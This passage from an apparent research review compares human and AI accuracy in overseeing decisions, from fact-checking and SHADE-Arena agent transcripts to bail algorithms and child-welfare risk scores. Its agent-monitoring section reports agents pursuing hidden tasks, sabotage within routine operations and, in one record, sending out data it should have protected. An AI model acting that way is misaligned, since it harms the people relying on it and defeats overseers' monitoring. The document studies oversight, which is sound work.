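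This figure compares the result with people's accuracy whenever they were better than the AI, and it gives small tests about as much weight as large ones, so it does not mean that routing usually made the AI worse. On all 3,163 questions reserved for testing, a simple policy was 0.9 points more accurate than each of the two models alone, a small but statistically significant gain. The policy used the people's answer if the three workers agreed with each other more closely than the model's five answers did, and otherwise kept the model's.

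### The three studies on one scale

The table expresses the main results as the gap closed. Rows for Shi and colleagues that involve routing use the simple agreement policy. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Study | Arrangement | AI alone | With people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Routing, people unaided | 87.7% | 89.3% | 13% |
| Jain and colleagues | Routing, people with quotations | 87.7% | 91.3% | 29% |
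| Jain and colleagues | Routing, practised people unaided | 87.7% | 90.3% | 21% |
| Jain and colleagues | Routing, practised people with quotations | 87.7% | 90.5% | 23% |
| Xu and colleagues | Routing, people unaided | 68.9% | 69.3% | 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Routing, people with two candidate answers | 68.9% | 69.3% | 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Routing, people with subtasks | 68.9% | 69.2% | 1% |
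| Shi and colleagues | Routing, Sonnet and unaided people | 67.0% | 67.9% | 3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Routing, Gemini and unaided people | 64.9% | 65.7% | 3% |
| Shi and colleagues | People with Sonnet's candidate answers decide everything | 67.0% | 63.3% | −11% |
| Shi and colleagues | People with Gemini's subtasks decide everything | 64.9% | 66.5% | 5% |

The last two rows come closest to ordinary review, because a person saw material from the AI and then decided every case. People who saw Gemini's subtasks corrected fewer of its errors than unaided people did, but they kept many more of its right answers, so they did slightly better than Gemini alone.

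### Why the fact-checking study did better

The kind of assistance cannot be the main reason that routing worked better in the fact-checking study than in the two later studies. Even with unaided people, routing closed 13% of the gap in the fact-checking study, compared with 1% and 3% in the later ones. Assistance may have widened the difference, since neither later study tried showing evidence without an answer. But the third round of fact-checking suggests that quotations would add little for practised people.

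The later results support overreliance as the explanation. Fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdicts caught about 16 percentage points fewer of its errors than unaided fact-checkers, and people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected 16 points fewer of Sonnet's errors than people who didn't. The tasks and measurements differ, so the similar size of the two drops is partly chance, but both results are in the same direction.

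The difference in accuracy between people and the AI explains much of the disappointing result in Xu and colleagues' study. The table shows how people and the AI did in the two studies when the AI's confidence was low. As before, some of the figures are calculated from the published totals.

| | AI, other questions | AI, low confidence | People, other questions | People, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
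| Jain and colleagues | 92% | 61% | 82% | 71% |
| Xu and colleagues | 73% | 38% | 52% | 35% |

In both studies, low confidence was a good sign that the AI might be wrong. The AI's accuracy also fell more than people's did on low-confidence items, by about 21 points more in the fact-checking study and 19 in the later study. The fact-checkers started 10 points behind the AI, so they ended up well ahead on the low-confidence sentences. The workers in the later study started 21 points behind, so they did not quite catch up. The comparison is approximate because Xu and colleagues took low-confidence questions from every test rather than the lowest-confidence questions overall.

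This cannot explain the results of Shi and colleagues, because the workers in their study were nearly as accurate as the models. The difficulty was telling whether to use the worker's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues measured how often a model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, so many errors still came with high confidence.

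Better calibration would not necessarily solve this. Calibration means that answers given with 65% confidence are right 65% of the time. An AI that is right on 65% of all questions and reports 65% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone find the errors. For routing to work, confidence must be lower on the AI's errors than on its right answers, especially on errors that people can correct.

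Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by their content. They instructed another language model to decide whether a person or the AI should answer each question, based on patterns such as those Xu and colleagues had noticed, that people did well on simple facts they could look up and on signs of social manipulation. Routing this way was on average 1.1 points less accurate than using the AI alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. Rules about human strengths may therefore need retesting for each new task.

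The type of task also seems to matter. Someone who looks up a fact can find information that the AI missed, and routing did comparatively well on the fact searches in the two later studies too. In Xu and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy on fact searches from 86.7% to 88.3%, which closed 12% of the gap, but the gain was only three questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, the best policy raised Sonnet's accuracy on fact searches from 81.2% to 86.2%, which closed 27% of the gap. It barely helped Gemini, which was already right on 89.2%. People were right on 80.4% of the same questions, which made them about as accurate as Sonnet and much less accurate than Gemini.

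Differences in method may also explain part of the gap between the studies. The fact-checking study used five or six workers per sentence instead of three, dealt with a single task, and tuned its threshold on the same sentences it used to report results. An organisation that fits one rule to a mixture of tasks and then applies it to new cases should expect results closer to the later ones.

### Judging what AI agents do

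An AI agent carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question, so a reviewer may have to judge a plan or a long record of actions. Some tests in the two later studies involve such judgements.

People did well at deciding whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a plan. Of the 511 test plans in Shi and colleagues' study, people judged 84.7% correctly, Gemini 83.6% and Sonnet 78.3%. Using people's answers instead of Sonnet's would have closed 29% of the gap between Sonnet's accuracy and 100%.

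Among tasks that named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 unsafe ones that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused one that people accepted. So people mostly made the robot safer but also added some needless refusals, which is worthwhile if an unsafe action does much more harm than a refusal.

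Routing lost most of this advantage. It raised Sonnet's accuracy on the robot plans by only one point, because Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. The agreement policy treated those answers as certain and kept them, which blocked 39 corrections that people would have made. Assistance also appeared to weaken people's judgement, though the same doubts about cause apply. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with candidate answers.

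People did less well with records of agents at work. In the SHADE-Arena test, they read how an agent had handled routine jobs, such as processing invoices, and judged whether it had behaved suspiciously. In Shi and colleagues' study, people judged 61% of about 105 records correctly, compared with 69% for Sonnet and 72% for Gemini. In Xu and colleagues' study, people judged 42% of 64 records correctly, compared with 58% for GPT-5-mini. Simple routing changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in either study.

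Xu and colleagues found that people tended to notice signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting sabotage within routine operations. People also did slightly better than the AI at finding hidden aims in conversations, where they caught attempts at social manipulation. Lay reviewers might therefore be more useful to an organisation if they check an agent's conversations rather than its technical records. Software engineers or accountants might do much better with the records, but neither study tested such specialists.

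Reference answers are also harder to establish for agents' work. In one SHADE-Arena record, people with assistance seemed to have relied too much on an AI verdict of "suspicious" that was wrong according to the reference answer. But when Shi and colleagues read the record, they found that the agent had sent out data it should have protected. The reference answer apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded, not whether its behaviour was suspicious.

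These tests also leave out many of the tasks that AI already does well, because Shi and colleagues set a 70% limit for their screening model. One test they rejected involved finding hidden backdoors in computer code, and the model got 95.8% of it right. At that error rate, reviewers would have to be about 23 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one before they reduced the number of errors. In the fact-checking study, that ratio on the low-confidence sentences was about two for unaided workers and about three for those with quotations.

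## What records of deployed systems show

Courts and child welfare offices have used algorithms for years, and their records contain thousands of cases in which a reviewer accepted or overrode a recommendation about a real person. The reviewers made these decisions in their ordinary jobs, not under the artificial conditions of an experiment. But the records seldom contain a reference answer. The algorithms are also much simpler than language models, and some only add up points for facts such as past convictions.

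### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Suppose an algorithm advises a judge whether to release or detain each arrested person until trial. The judge wants to detain only people who would otherwise commit misconduct, which here means missing a court date or committing a new crime. If she releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, the court will learn whether she was right, but it can't learn this if she detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, because that person has no chance to commit misconduct. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes appear in the data.

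Suppose the algorithm recommends release for 1,000 defendants and the judge detains 120 of them. Of the 880 she releases, 123 (14%) commit misconduct. If she chose the 120 at random, about 17 of them would have committed misconduct if released. If she was good at recognising dangerous people, the number might have been 100. Her records would be identical in both cases, because they cannot show what detained people would have done if released. Comparing the detained people with released people who have the same risk score does not solve this problem, because she may have detained them for a reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness.

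Random assignment of cases can help estimate what the misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released. In some courts, defendants go to whichever judge is on duty, so over time all the judges see a similar mix of people. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. A more lenient colleague releases 90%, with a misconduct rate of 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone, including those the first judge detained, would see a rate of 14%.

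So of every 100 defendants the first judge sees, 14 would commit misconduct if released. She releases 9.6 of these (12% of 80) and detains the other 4.4. About 22% of the 20 people she detains would therefore have committed misconduct, which is better than the 14% she would get by choosing at random. Researchers can now judge her overrides as a group, although nobody can tell which of the 20 would have committed misconduct.

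### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method on 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, releasing 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing. Slightly more than half of the overrides were therefore detentions, and nobody could observe whether these were correct.

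A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is dangerous, or because she wants to release more or fewer people overall. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

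On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (the 95% interval is roughly 78% to 100%). An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain. Without random assignment, the same records would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

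Angelova and colleagues also calculate that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. Per 100 defendants, releasing everyone would have led to about 15 cases of misconduct instead of about 13, with 17 fewer people detained.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The researchers could not reliably identify every judge who beat the algorithm, so they compared judges for whom the evidence of underperformance was weak with all the rest. The first group reduced the misconduct rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the rest raised it by 3.5.

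Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. They also had similar experience, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The groups differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not have:

- In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the others to demographic factors such as race.
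- The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct.
- When somebody on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them over the next four shifts. The better judges hardly reacted.

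These comparisons do not prove that better use of information caused the better results, but they suggest what a court could try to teach its judges. The judges in this court usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges with more time might discover more information that the algorithm lacks.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

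Researchers can also get around the selective labels problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the algorithm's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge either released the defendant without payment or required cash bail for release. In a random half of the cases, the judge also saw risk scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment algorithm.

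The invented figures below show how the comparison works, with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Judge alone | Judge with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Released without payment, no misconduct | 560 | 575 |
| Released without payment, misconduct | 140 | 145 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the bail orders were unnecessary. But the cases were randomly assigned to the two groups, so both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released without payment. If the judge released 15 more of these people with the algorithm's help, there were 15 fewer unnecessary bail orders. There were also 5 more releases that ended in misconduct, so the algorithm's help reduced total errors by 10.

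In the real trial, the scores made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25% after seeing it, but the overrides did not become more accurate.

The comparison with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case by itself. When it would have released someone for whom the judge set bail, the outcome of release is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. Even in the best case, the algorithm alone would have led to more unnecessary bail orders than the judge did, with or without its help. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set bail in 25%.

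Whether this makes the algorithm worse overall depends on how the county weighs the two kinds of error. For preventing new violent crimes, the evidence favours the judge even if an unnecessary bail order is only about a third as bad as a missed crime, but for preventing missed court dates, it does so only if an unnecessary order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. None of the weightings tested, from 1:100 to 100:1, clearly favoured the algorithm.

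The judge with the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone, which is the test that review has to pass. But the judge did just as well without the algorithm. The county therefore had good reason to keep its reviewer and much less reason to keep the AI, as in Office B, where the officials were good and the AI was weaker. The researchers call these results an illustration of their method, because the data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

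Different comparisons may partly explain why the Wisconsin judge succeeded and most judges in the other city failed. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged. An algorithm that ranks defendants well but recommends bail too readily could do better than a judge under the first method but worse under the second. If that happened in Dane County, the county could have removed many of the errors by changing the algorithm's threshold, without anyone overriding it. The two places also used different algorithms, so the records can't show how much the choice of comparison mattered.

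In *Man and machine*, a review of research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice, Dyevre (2026) concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges decide much as they would without the algorithm, accuracy after review will be close to that of judges working alone. Whether this helps or harms defendants depends on whether the judge or the algorithm is more accurate.

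### Call workers and a faulty risk score

Child welfare provides a rare test of whether reviewers notice when a system goes wrong. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them an algorithm that uses government records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the algorithm marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

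The county later found that a technical fault had given the algorithm some wrong inputs, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with corrected inputs and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data include 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which workers had a real choice. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

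Workers investigated 66% of all reports the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have been marked as mandatory, whatever score they saw.

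The tool did influence which families the workers chose to investigate, so they were not simply ignoring its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. Workers had investigated 58% of the reports that would have been mandatory, and this rose to 71% afterwards, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

The workers probably succeeded because they heard the caller's account and could open the government records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and nobody yet knows whether workers who have always had a score would do as well. The workers corrected individual cases but apparently didn't notice that the system had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed if the tool had displayed its inputs, although this could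 also have discouraged them from looking at the original records.

The study shows that reviewers can resist wrong scores in real work, but it shows less about whether children were safer. It compares workers' decisions with the score that the same algorithm would have given with correct inputs. A worker who agrees with this score has compensated for the fault, but the score can still be a poor prediction. The 57% is also not the share of mistakes that workers missed, since a report that does not deserve the mandatory label may still deserve an investigation.

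After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family should receive services, which gives some evidence about outcomes. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that workers were right to investigate the reports with scores that were too low. But the decision about services is another official's judgment and doesn't measure harm to the child. It is also made only for reports that workers chose to investigate, so these figures leave out any child in danger whose report was dismissed.

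De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on sentencing in Maryland, where human errors produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The call workers did nearly the opposite, correcting scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. An organisation whose reviewers catch one kind of error therefore can't assume that they also catch the other.

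### How often reviewers override and how often they are right

Many organisations can count overrides, but few know how many were right. Override frequency is the share of all decisions that reviewers change, and override accuracy is the share of those changes that correct a wrong decision. The table shows three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 100 of which are wrong.

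| Reviewer | Overrides | Right overrides | Override accuracy | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 50 | 74% | 68 |
| B | 68 | 10 | 15% | 148 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 100% | 90 |

A and B override equally often, but A removes about a third of the errors and B increases them by almost half. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. C's overrides are always right, but he misses 90 errors. An office that measures only override accuracy could therefore give an excellent rating to a reviewer who overrides too rarely.

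In hiring, the frequency of overrides did predict results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied managers who could overrule a job test's recommendations. According to Angelova and colleagues, they found that managers who overruled more often ended up with worse hires. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. The finding also compares managers with one another, so by itself it does not show how a firm would do if it always followed the test.

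In the bail study, by contrast, override frequency did not distinguish the better judges from the others. Both results make sense. Reviewers who override most will do the most damage if everybody's overrides are mostly wrong, but frequency is a poor guide to performance if some reviewers are much better than others at choosing when to override.

Research on doctors who depart from medical guidelines is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat in which most departures had no measurable justification. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because doctors know when the guidelines don't apply. A doctor who departs from a guideline faces the same problem as a reviewer who overrides an AI system.

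How often reviewers override recommendations can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed.

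Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. She concludes that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect from certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant reoffends. Judges who follow a recommendation for this reason may still doubt that it is right.

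The override rate can stay low even when a tool's recommendations change drastically. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool for immigration officers that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. An agency that monitored only the override rate would have seen little sign of the change.

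The same uncertainty affects the hospital records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, which show that radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time. To learn whether this was progress or complacency, the hospital would need experts to recheck a sample of both rejected and accepted findings without knowing what the first radiologist decided.

Such an audit is possible where the right answer already exists, as in a scan or a benefit file. De-Arteaga and colleagues call these diagnostic tasks and contrast them with prognostic tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. An organisation can audit real cases or plant known errors in diagnostic tasks. It needs random assignment or something similar for prognostic tasks, because experts can't check, for example, whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

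### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments rely on a skill that nobody has shown reviewers to have. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise that officials can use their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

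Green finds a weakness in each approach. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most controversial systems, because a human already makes the final decision. Discretion does not help if people override good advice and accept bad advice. Policies that require meaningful oversight do not define it, and are usually based on the assumption that reviewers need authority to disagree, an understanding of the system and independence from its advice. Green argues that judges already have the authority and often use it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong answers, and that automation bias persists even after training.

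Green argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to people with little power. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Green accepts that the officers could have been more careful, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose and supplied a system that was usually wrong.

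He concludes from this that if an algorithm is so unreliable that officials must often override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He therefore objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Arithmetic supports his objection. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, and a rule that rewards disagreement would encourage that reviewer to overturn correct decisions.

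Some of Green's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He cites several studies in which judges overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates. This shows that the judges were harsher than the algorithm, but not that they were less accurate, because we don't know what the detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues later compared judges' accuracy with an algorithm's in one city, and their results mostly support Green.

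### Replies to Green

The strongest counterexample is Allegheny County, where call workers resisted many wrong scores. Green mentions it in half a sentence and contrasts it with a study in which wrong advice made experts less accurate. The two findings are compatible, since the wrong scores may still have led the call workers to make some worse decisions.

The county's experience also shows a limit of his advice to improve a flawed algorithm or abandon it, because an agency can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that technical faults are always a risk. Until someone discovers the fault, reviewers may be the only protection. In Dane County, too, the judge avoided many unnecessary bail orders that the algorithm would have made.

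A second reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which organisations can change. Sterz and colleagues take Green's criticism seriously but regard the evidence as mixed. They say that an effective overseer needs power, knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions, and that these depend on the design of the system, the overseer's abilities and the working environment. They also say that the right design varies with the task. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

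The call workers seem to have met these conditions fairly well. They could dismiss a report, though sometimes only with approval, and they could look at correct records. The bail judges had at least as much power but much less opportunity to learn about the defendant. This comparison supports the reply, but it does not explain why a few judges beat the algorithm with the same reports and the same short hearings as their colleagues. An agency also cannot use the conditions to predict whether its reviewers will succeed, because "enough" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, and the agency may have to test its reviewers to find out whether they have it.

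Green agrees that oversight could improve, and says how much is an open empirical question. He suggests testing arrangements in which people decide before they see the algorithm's advice, or must justify each override in writing. However, he doubts that better training or design can remove the basic problem that reviewers must check a system that predicts better than they do. He thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. That may be true when the reviewer has only the information the algorithm used, but a call worker who can see that a family's history is missing from the score has an easier task.

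The two sides are closer on what agencies should do. Green proposes that an agency publish its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before it starts using the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues' conditions could help the agency decide what to test. A trial like the one in Dane County would supply some of the evidence, although that trial's interim results would have given the county little reason to adopt the algorithm to improve accuracy.
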